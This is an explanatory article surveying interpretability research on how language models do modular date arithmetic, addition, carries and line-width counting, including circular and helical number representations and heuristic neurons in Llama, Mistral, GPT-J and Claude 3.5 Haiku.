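Finding the month six months after August requires addition modulo 12, and similar questions about weekdays require addition modulo 7. A model could answer them with the Clock algorithm. For the August question, it would place the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart, and rotate August by 180 degrees to reach February.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles that this method would need. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break a model's vectors into many simpler directions, and grouped similar directions. In GPT-2, one group represented the weekdays, another the months and another the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a newer model, also had circles for weekdays and months.

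They then gave the models 49 weekday questions, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would achieve, so having the circles is not enough to answer the questions. Mistral and Llama failed when the same problems were written in mathematical form, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

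To test whether the two better models use the circles, Engels and colleagues replaced the point for one day with the point for another and overwrote the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's direction from the centre, so the models read the starting day from the angle.

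This experiment changes the starting day, but it doesn't show how the model adds two days to it. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer in layer 25 of Mistral, after subtracting everything that depended on only the starting day or only the number of days. They suggested that the late MLP layers might run something like the Clock or the Pizza. But the same circle would appear if the model worked out the answer another way and then represented the result as a weekday.

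### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues looked for the rotation in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts the result to February. They studied questions about months, weekdays and hours on the 24-hour clock, with steps of up to two full cycles, and compared them with sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

They first looked for where the model combines the month with the number of months. For each piece of information, such as the starting month, they trained a procedure to find a few directions in the model's vector that carry it. They could then copy only those directions from one question to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

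At the last token of the question, just before the MLP in layer 18, copying the starting month worked in 93% of test cases and copying the number of months in 98%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but copying the answer worked in 85% of cases. The same change occurred at the same layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, although the two operands of an ordinary sum were harder to separate. This is good evidence that one MLP does much of the combining in all four tasks.

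If the model rotated August around a circle of months, that circle should be present where the model combines the inputs. Probes detected the circle at the month's own token, but at the last token they could not reliably detect it until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had appeared. In layer 18, the vectors for date questions instead lay on the same circles as those for ordinary sums, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

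On those circles, August and six leave remainders of 0 and 0 for period 2, 3 and 1 for period 5, and 8 and 6 for period 10. The remainders of the sum are 0, 4 and 4. These remainders fit 14, but also 4 and 24, which would mean April and December. A longer period can separate these sums. On a circle of period 20, 4 and 14 are opposite each other, and on a circle of period 50, 4 and 24 are 144 degrees apart. Feucht and colleagues found signs of both periods in the months questions.

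The patching experiments support the same account. Copying the result of an ordinary sum into a date question produced the matching month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching.

Copying in the other direction, from a months question into an ordinary sum, shows which number the model had reached. Sums of 3 and 15 both stand for March, so they would be the same point on a circle of 12 months. But after patching, the model output different numbers for them. This is hard to explain if the model had rotated around the months, because it would already have lost the difference.

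Feucht and colleagues report that this kind of patching recovered the correct sum in 63% of interventions. Their text gives this figure for questions about months that the model answers wrongly, such as twenty months after October, where the sum is 30. Their graph shows a similar rate for questions about months in general, but it also counts outputs that are exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, as correct. The rate for exact sums must therefore be somewhat lower. The researchers suggest that the extra 100 appears because sums about dates are always small, so the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds.

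The evidence that the model uses the circles themselves is weaker. Moving the vector to the position of a different sum also worked on average for date questions, even though the researchers had trained the probes that locate the circles only on ordinary sums. But they again had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and the results varied by question. The change worked for most target months with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

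### How 28 neurons add

If x is the vector that enters one of Llama's gated MLP layers, each neuron adds

SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × d

to the residual stream. The gate weights g and the up weights u each turn the vector into a single number. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The down weights d give the direction in which the neuron changes the residual stream.

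Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, whose down weights pointed largely in the directions that carry the answer to a sum. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum at one of the model's periods, from 2 to 100, and the neuron writes to the circle for that period. Nearly all the neurons that matter for dates are among these 28, including all 16 that the researchers identified for months.

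The researchers set the activity of the 28 neurons to zero to test their importance. They also tried keeping the 28 and setting all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero.

| Questions | Unaltered model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
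| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The 28 neurons do most of this layer's part of the calculation. The other layers, which were intact throughout, must also do part of it, since accuracy without the 28 neurons is still far above guessing. When only the 28 were kept in this layer, most of the extra errors in ordinary sums involved two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods.

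On questions about hours, the gate weights and up weights read different operands in 17 of the 28 neurons. One neuron with period 5 has a gate that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00. Its up weights respond when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, such as 6 or 11. When both respond, their product is large, and the sum of the two numbers must also leave a remainder of 1, as in 15 + 6 = 21.

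The school identities show why multiplication helps. If the gate and up weights produced pure waves in a and b, their product would be

cos(wa) · cos(wb) = ½·cos(w(a+b)) + ½·cos(w(a−b)),

where w is 2π/5 for a neuron with period 5. The first term is a wave in the sum, which the model needs. The second depends on the difference between the operands, and other neurons with different preferred positions could cancel it. The measured outputs do combine in roughly the right way. For four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, and the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points to about 2, the remainder of 22.

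This is more direct evidence of multiplication than researchers have from GPT-J, where they could not isolate the step that combines the operands. But it doesn't establish that Llama uses the Clock. The other 11 neurons read both operands through both sets of weights, and all 28 do so for ordinary sums. Nanda and colleagues also compared neuron activity in their small network with the terms of the Clock's identities, which Feucht and colleagues did not do for Llama.

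Two of the neurons have period 2 and push the vector in opposite directions. One responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. When the researchers switched off only these two, the model gave less probability to the right answer and more to its neighbours. For a sum of 14, that would mean confusing February with January and March. This supports the suggestion that models keep small circles because these sharpen an imprecise reading of the larger ones.

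### Errors in date questions

A circle has no beginning or end. If Llama rotated round the months, two months after December should be as easy as two months after March. In fact, accuracy falls steeply each time the sum passes the end of a cycle:

| Sum before wrapping | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the first cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| In the second cycle | 68% | 88% | 81% |
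| In the third cycle | 31% | 25% | 18% |

Together with the sums that patching recovered, this suggests that Llama often adds correctly and then fails to convert the result. Feucht and colleagues did not study how it does the conversion. The model might subtract 12, or it might have learned separately that 14 means February.

The results for weekdays are also less tidy than those for months. When the researchers patched weekday questions into ordinary sums, the results were consistently 4 higher than they would be if Monday were 1, so the model seemed to treat Monday as 5. But steering worked best when the researchers counted Saturday as 0. The two numberings may be compatible, because Saturday is 10 if Monday is 5, and circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 do not distinguish 10 from 0. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days, but the ablations show that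 it uses the addition neurons for weekday questions.

Other results suggest that passing December may not always be the difficulty. Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the model, correctly answered 143 of Engels and colleagues' 144 month questions, 78 of which pass December. Those questions had a different introduction, and only month names counted as possible answers. Wording can matter a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B answered 81% of the months questions correctly in their standard form, but only 19% when they asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth.

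Mistral's errors follow another pattern. In Engels and colleagues' results, 17 of its 19 wrong months were exactly one month too early, such as April for four months from January. It also got all seven questions about "seven days from" a weekday wrong, although the answer is the same weekday. People make similar mistakes when they count the starting day as day one. Six of the 19 month errors were on questions that did not pass December, so Mistral may use a different method from Llama. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and warn against assuming that other models share its mechanism.

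A person might use the same general method as Llama. People used to writing dates as numbers can add 8 and 6, subtract 12 and get February, although Goodfire imagines someone reciting the months from August or picturing them in a circle. The main difference is in how Llama does the addition.

### What the weekday circle represents

If Llama does not add by moving round the weekday circle, the circle may serve mainly to identify the days. But Engels and colleagues had found a hint in Mistral that the circle also represents time continuously. The phrase "very early on Monday" gave a point slightly nearer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" gave one slightly nearer to Tuesday.

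Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same kind of shift, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the point about as far. They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the point for Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. A move of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

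When Gupta and colleagues moved the point steadily round the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed in steps, with little change near each weekday and rapid change in between. They also looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days, but sentences that left open which of two days was meant did not produce points between them. The point stayed near one of the days and moved closer to the centre of the circle. The researchers conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states.

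Their result does not by itself rule out adding on the circle, because adding whole days never requires a point between two days. But it fits well with Feucht and colleagues' account, in which Llama takes the day from the circle and adds in a different code. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete in ordinary language, so the result may not extend to continuous quantities.

### Fitting a word on a line

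Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where the lines break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The task is harder for a model than for a person looking at a page, because the model receives tokens without their character counts. The text doesn't state the line width either, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines.

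In one test passage, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42 characters. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so the right prediction is a line break. If the next word were "tin", it would fit.

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

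### The character count on a curve

The researchers averaged Haiku's vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of their variation. Plotted in the first three, the curve looks like a helix, much like the number helix in GPT-J.

A curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for every count. If all 150 counts lay on a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the vectors at the far end would be enormous. Separate directions would take up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without very long vectors. A probe that assumed a straight line still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so its success was weak evidence about the shape of the representation.

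Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features, or directions that respond to a recognisable property, that together cover the curve. One responds when the line has about 35 to 55 characters and another when it has about 45 to 65. For most character counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give a more exact position. The ranges get wider as the line gets longer. The researchers compare the features with place cells, neurons in the brains of mice and other mammals that respond when the animal is in a particular place.

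Haiku seems to work out the character count from the number of tokens and their typical length, rather than by adding up characters one at a time. For the first few tokens of a line, an attention head in the first layer attends only to the previous line break, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output amounts to a number of tokens multiplied by four, roughly the average length of a token, with a correction if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than usual. Different heads switch at different distances from the break, so their combined output can track the count along the whole line.

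Heads in the second layer refine this estimate. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers together reach 0.97. Even after the second layer, probes are typically off by about five characters, which is too imprecise for many decisions about a single word, but the representation becomes sharper in later layers.

### Comparing the count with the line width

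At each line break, Haiku also represents the width of the line just ended, on a similar curve. An attention head can compare points on the two curves because its attention depends on a dot product, which measures how well two vectors line up. If the curves were simple circles, the dot product of the points for count i and width k would be proportional to cos(w(k−i)), where w is the angle between neighbouring counts. It would depend only on the difference k−i, like the scores that the Clock gives its candidate answers.

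The head can also turn one circle by a fixed amount before the comparison. The score then becomes

cos(w(k − i − ε)),

which is highest when exactly ε characters are left. Haiku's curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do much the same thing. These boundary heads twist the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. As the end of the line approaches, they attend strongly to the previous line break. The method works for any line width, since only the difference matters.

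One such head is not enough to determine how many characters are left. The output of one boundary head, for example, was about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku therefore uses several heads, usually in sets of about three, each with a different offset. The sum of their outputs shows clearly how many characters are left.

The model then has to compare that number with the length of the next word. Late in the network, the two quantities are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues calculated such a boundary from average vectors, and it predicted line breaks in real text with a score of 0.91 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In the test passage, the feature that contributed most to the line break had two main inputs, a feature for the word "aluminum"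 and a feature for the approaching end of the line. The model had therefore represented the likely next word before it output a line break instead.

### Changing the count

Interventions confirm that Haiku uses these curves. When the researchers removed the six directions for the character count from an early layer, predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. In the passage with 42 characters on the current line, they replaced the average vector for 42 with the averages for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum", even when they changed only the six directions. They could also control the decision by altering the number of characters left.

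Some of the heads that look for the previous line break also attend to the characters @@, which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to computer code. In such a file, it can make sense to start counting from there. The researchers used this knowledge to mislead the model in a new way. When they put @@ into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to both @@ and the previous line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted the next one.

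The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters to check whether any odd pair would have the same effect. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, but a line break remained the most likely prediction. A few, such as >> and ||, disrupted the prediction much more, and most of these also come from code. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. This is convincing evidence for the role of the heads, because the researchers used that role to predict a mistake they had not seen before.

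Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles a next word of more than one token.

There is less evidence from other models. T-Tech's replication, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), found similar curves in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, though usually in somewhat later layers. Pythia-410m predicted 64% of the line breaks correctly, while the larger GPT-2-XL predicted only 20%, which T-Tech attributes mainly to differences in training data. T-Tech did not intervene on the models and wrapped every text at 150 characters, so its results show that the models keep track of their position in the line, but not that they compare it with the line width as Haiku does.

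### Counting and judging by eye

A person can usually see whether the next word will fit on a line. To be certain, they can count the letters and spaces already written, subtract the total from the line width and compare the result with the length of the word. Haiku follows the same steps, representing the characters used, the line width, the space left and the length of the next word. But it estimates the characters used from the number and typical length of its tokens, and it finds the space left by lining up two curves.

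The method's accuracy is more like that of judging by eye. It gives a quick estimate that becomes less precise over longer distances, and misleading surroundings can throw it off. Gurnee and colleagues compare the effect of @@ with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter, but they do not claim that the causes are the same. @@ would not mislead a person who counts carefully, because it would only add two characters to the total.

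## Adding by rough estimate and last digit

Several studies of how language models add do not mention rotation. They report that a model either estimates the size of the sum and works out the last digit separately, or combines many simple rules about the numbers. Research on the number helix also examined two of these models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so both lines of research may describe the same neurons.

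### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku's MLP layers with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They drew a graph of how the active features influence each other and the answer.

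The graph contains two main paths:

- **Rough size.** Features for adding a number near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. That feature leads to another for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for an operand that ends in 9 lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. That feature leads to another for a sum ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The estimate doesn't need to be very accurate, since anything between 90 and 100 gives the same answer. An estimate just outside that range would put the answer off by 10, as GPT-J's answers often are. The model also doesn't need to carry a 1, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes what the units contribute.

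Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature, and point out that many people also memorise the sums of single digits. The rough estimate is less like the school method, although Haiku's answer described carrying a 1 when the researchers asked how it had got 95.

The same lookup-table feature is active in many texts that contain no written sum. One is a list of scientific references in which Haiku has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature helped Haiku predict that an observation of 38 or 39 minutes that began at minute 6 would end at minute 45.

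Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Because a multiplication follows, they also activate later features that lead to 27.

The journal experiment is good evidence for the lookup-table feature because it changed the output of Haiku itself. The evidence for the graph as a whole is weaker, because the graph describes the imitation network. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful cases capture only a small part of what the model does.

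### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". They studied Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering the four basic operations with operands up to 300.

They first used activation patching to find the parts of Llama-3-8B that matter: the MLP layers and a few attention heads, which copy the operands and the operator to the last token. When they replaced the activity of everything else with its average, this circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. That figure depends on how close the right answer's logit comes to the highest logit, so unlike accuracy, it can stay high even when a wrong answer has a slightly higher logit.

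From layer 16 onwards, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to do the arithmetic. The important neurons differ between operations, so the researchers examined 3,200 neurons for each. Most responded to a simple pattern:

- a range, such as a result from 150 to 180
- a remainder, such as an operand that leaves 2 when divided by 5
- a digit pattern, such as a result with a 6 in the tens place
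- two equal operands
- in division, one of a few particular results

Many of these neurons also raise the scores of the answers that fit their pattern. No single rule determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose that four rules apply to 36 + 59 and each adds one point to every answer that fits:

| Rule | 85 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from 70 to 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
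| Result from 90 to 120 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, using a fairly loose criterion. If a rule covers 1,000 prompts, a neuron matches it when at least 600 of those prompts are among the 1,000 that activate the neuron most. A neuron can also match several rules.

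To test the rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons that matched a given rule. Accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. They also worked out which rules should apply to individual prompts and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. This did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons that matched other rules. The experiments show that the labels predict which prompts a neuron matters for, but not that a label fully describes a neuron, because the researchers never replaced a neuron's activity with what its rule predicts.

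### Why the researchers say it is not an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a single, robust procedure that works for any numbers, such as the column addition that children learn. They place the bag of heuristics between an algorithm and memorisation, because the model seems to have memorised many rules rather than many sums. The rules overlap, apply in no particular order and have exceptions. For example, a neuron that responds to most even first operands may not respond to 226.

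The bag of heuristics is also an algorithm in the broader sense of a series of steps from input to output. The model checks which rules apply, adds up their scores and chooses the answer with the highest total. The Clock algorithm also adds up scores that are ambiguous on their own, but its scores all come from one formula that holds for every pair of numbers, whereas separately learned rules may have gaps.

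Llama-3-8B got 97% of these additions right. GPT-J got only 23%, though it reached 80.5% when Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and added an instruction. The errors do not seem to come from gaps in the rules. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but that those neurons raised the score of the right answer slightly less. A noisy rotation could also produce weak scores, so the errors are not evidence for one account over the other.

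The rules also don't explain how a neuron that responds to results ending in 5 gets the last digit from the operands. A rough range is easy, because a neuron can add the sizes of the two operands and respond when the total is large enough. The last digit is harder because it does not rise steadily with size. Probes could read the answer in Llama-3-8B from about layer 16, so many neurons in later layers may be turning an already computed sum into scores. This would match GPT-J, where later layers mainly read out a sum built by earlier ones.

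Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B at different points in its training. The final rules appeared gradually, and the researchers found no sign that these rules had replaced another method. But their earliest snapshot came after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, when the model was already good at arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier method.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

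Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a model uses the same neurons when a calculation appears as symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. They studied three Llama 3 models and reported most of their results for Llama-3-8B. They ranked the neurons by importance for each format, then kept those that ranked highly in all three formats.

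For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons among the top few hundred in each layer were enough to restore nearly all the performance. This test left the attention heads and the layers before 16 intact, so it covers only the later part of the calculation.

The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of the neurons shared among roughly the top 50 per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while doing the same with an equal number of random neurons corrected almost none.

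Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from different circuits. The experiment is strong evidence that the neurons carry the answer in the same form in every format, but weaker evidence about the cause of the failures. The successful run had already computed the answer, so copying these neurons could correct an error that arose much earlier, such as a misread operand in a word problem.

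The neurons respond similarly across formats, but not identically. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same rule types in all three formats, and the average across the four operations was 30.6%. When partial overlap is counted, pairs of formats averaged 0.83 for addition, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of rule types. Some of the differences may come from the cutoff, since a small change in activity can move a neuron across it.

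Most labels concerned the result. For addition problems written as symbols, 808 shared neurons matched a digit pattern in the result, 596 a remainder and 387 a range. Only 222 matched a digit pattern in an operand. This supports the idea that many of these neurons work with a sum the model has already formed.

### Separate circuits for separate digits

Column addition handles the units, tens and hundreds separately, linking them by carries. *Modular Arithmetic* reports a similar separation in models that receive three-digit numbers as single tokens. For each place, the researchers looked for the neurons whose activity best distinguished one pair of digits from another, such as 7 + 1 from 4 + 5. They then copied those neurons' activity from one sum to another.

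For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the units neurons from the second sum into the first changed the answer to 573, so only the last digit changed. The table shows how often swapping a circuit changed the model's answer in exactly the intended way:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

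The circuits are real but large. In Llama 3 8B they include about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

None of these sums required carrying. In another test on Llama 3 8B, the researchers copied the units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231, which equals 578. This raised the probability of 572 much more than that of 582, the answer expected if the units step also produced the carry, as it does in column addition. The units circuit therefore seems to supply a digit without passing on a carry, and the researchers suggest that the model handles carries elsewhere.

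The result does not fit Haiku's method very well either. If Llama 3 8B kept a rough estimate near 578 and changed only the last digit to 2, it should prefer 582 to 572, because 582 is closer to 578. The model seems to represent the tens digit more definitely than a rough estimate would.

### When carries become readable

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used probes to find out when different kinds of information become readable in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This model got all of its one- and two-digit additions right and 95.3% of those with six digits. Yan divides the process into four stages:

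1. By about layer 14, probes can tell whether a problem has the form a + b, b + a or a + a.
2. Between layers 14 and 19, they become able to detect carries and to identify the sum.
3. After about layer 28, they can reliably read the separate digits of the sum.
4. Between layers 23 and 31, the correct answer first becomes the model's top choice.

Yan compares this sequence to the way people calculate step by step, but it has only a limited resemblance to column addition. Here the sum seems to appear before its digits, whereas a pupil has the complete sum only after finding each digit in turn.

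Even that order is uncertain. The sums that the probes had to identify came in groups such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit, so that digit must have been readable by about layer 19. The later layer for separate digits may reflect the smaller dataset of only 1,000 problems.

Detecting a carry with a probe is also weak evidence that the model performs a carrying step. Anyone who knows that 36 + 59 = 95 can tell that the units produced a carry, because 5 is less than 9. A probe might therefore detect the carry in a model that found the sum some other way. Yan acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational.

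### Carrying while writing from left to right

The school method of addition starts on the right, so each carry is known before it is needed. A language model that writes a long answer digit by digit starts on the left, so it has to predict carries from columns it has not yet reached.

*The Shape of Addition* examines how Qwen3-4B does this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. The proposed method has two parts, which a smaller example can illustrate. To find the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the model needs the sum of that column, 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and the carry from the right. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the researchers calculate a "carry potential" of

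14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.

The carry is the whole-number part, 1, which makes the hundreds digit 6. The full answer is 651.

The carry potential is the sum of the remaining digits, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, divided by 100. A model that estimates it is estimating the size of everything to the right of the current column. Haiku does something similar with 36 + 59, where it combines an exact digit with a rough size. A model that estimates the carry potential still uses the column's own sum, as in column addition, but it doesn't have to work through the columns one by one to find the carry.

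The model's errors support this account. If it estimates the carry potential imprecisely, it should make most mistakes when the true value is close to a whole number. At 1.98, a slight overestimate would turn a carry of 1 into a carry of 2. Errors were most common near whole numbers and rare around values such as 1.5. A curve based on random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

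The researchers could also change the digit by moving the model's vector from the cluster for one carry towards the cluster for the next. They also used probes for the column sum and the carry potential to correct the model's output, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a separate comparison, the corrected output reached 96.0% with the true carry but only 90.5% with the true column sum, so the carry seems to be the main source of errors. The experiments used only the last layer and do not show how earlier layers compute either quantity.

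A model may learn to carry more systematically if its training requires it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that multiplies numbers and represents the incoming carry at the space before each digit of its answer. The paper suggests that large language models show no such process because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

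### Rules and waves

The heuristics and the helix are partly two descriptions of the same behaviour. A neuron whose activity repeats every 10 numbers implements a rule about the last digit. A neuron with period 2 implements a rule about odd and even numbers, and Feucht and colleagues found two such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. If a neuron's period is long enough, the peak of its activity covers a range of numbers.

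For last digits, the two descriptions are mathematically interchangeable. With d = n − 5, the rule "n ends in 5" is exactly

1/10 · [1 + 2·cos(36°d) + 2·cos(72°d) + 2·cos(108°d) + 2·cos(144°d) + cos(180°d)],

which equals 1 when n ends in 5 and 0 for every other whole number. The waves have periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Any other rule about the last digit is also a sum of waves with these periods, plus a constant. A researcher can therefore always find waves in a neuron that follows such a rule. What matters is how many the neuron needs. A single wave of period 10 that peaks at 5 is still at 81% of its maximum at 4 and 6, so it would also raise the scores of 94 and 96.

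Slow waves repeat, but ranges do not. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 95 peaks again at 195, whereas a neuron for results from 80 to 110 should be inactive at 195. In Nikankin and colleagues' examples from Llama-3-8B, one late neuron favours 63, 163, 263, 363, 663 and 963. They classify it by its digit pattern, but it also has a period of 100. Another favours 250 to 259 and no numbers 100 higher or lower, so it looks like a range rule. The model seems to contain both kinds of neuron.

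The researchers also see the accounts as partly compatible. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that models may combine methods. *Modular Arithmetic* suggests that some heuristic neurons are fragments of digit circuits. In a small sample from Llama 3 8B, a neuron for even results belonged to the units circuit, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit.

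Haiku's lookup-table features could also be parts of a circle. The imitation network uses only a few features at a time, which may lead it to split a smooth curve into separate pieces. Gurnee and colleagues studied line lengths in the same model and found ten features that each covered part of one continuous curve. A feature for 6 and 9 might similarly cover part of the circle.

The disagreement is about whether the neurons work together as one general procedure. If they rotate points on a circle, their combined output should be right for every pair of numbers, including pairs not used to fit the formula. A collection of separate rules could work well for some pairs and poorly for others.

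Researchers could test this by replacing the activity of the same neurons first with fitted waves and then with fitted rules. Both descriptions would need the same number of adjustable values and would be tested on sums not used for fitting. Kantamneni and Tegmark's waves kept about 75% of the performance in GPT-J, but nobody has reported a comparable figure for the rules. Fitting both on sums below 100 and testing them on sums from 100 to 198 would be especially useful, because a wave of period 100 repeats there and a range rule does not.

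Researchers could also test operands between whole numbers. In 36 + 59, they could gradually turn the point for 36 on the period-10 circle from 6 to 7, leaving the other circles unchanged. If the model adds by rotation, the point for the sum should turn steadily from 5 to 6. If it uses a lookup table, the point should stay near 5 and then move quickly to 6. The researchers would have to measure this point inside the model, because the written answer is a whole number either way.

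## Why training arrives at periodic codes for numbers

Networks start from random weights, and nothing in their design favours sines and cosines. Yet periodic codes appear both in small networks trained only on modular sums and in language models trained on general text. The causes seem to differ. The codes follow from the structure of the task in the small networks, while in language models they depend on how people write numbers and on the words that appear near those numbers.

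### Modular addition as a convolution

A network that adds modulo 113 receives a number such as 40 or 90 as a list of 113 entries with a single 1, not as a quantity. According to the forum post *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’ of the Nanda—Lieberum addition*, this input format makes the sines and cosines much less mysterious.

Such a list is a function, δₐ, that equals 1 at a and 0 at every other number. The network has to turn δₐ and δ_b into the function that equals 1 at a + b. A standard operation called convolution does exactly this. The convolution of two functions f and g is

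(f ∗ g)(c) = Σ f(x) · g(c − x),

where x runs over all 113 numbers and c − x wraps round. If f is δₐ and g is δ_b, the only product that isn't zero has x = a and c − x = b, which means c = a + b.

Computed directly, a convolution takes 113 products for each of 113 outputs, or 12,769 in all. The Fourier transform makes it much simpler. It turns δₐ into one value for each frequency k, e^(−2πika/113), which is compact notation for a point on a circle at an angle proportional to a. A single multiplication per frequency then combines the two numbers:

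e^(−2πika/113) · e^(−2πikb/113) = e^(−2πik(a+b)/113).

That reduces the number of products from 12,769 to 113, and no frequency affects any other. Writing the equation in sines and cosines gives the identities that the Clock algorithm uses.

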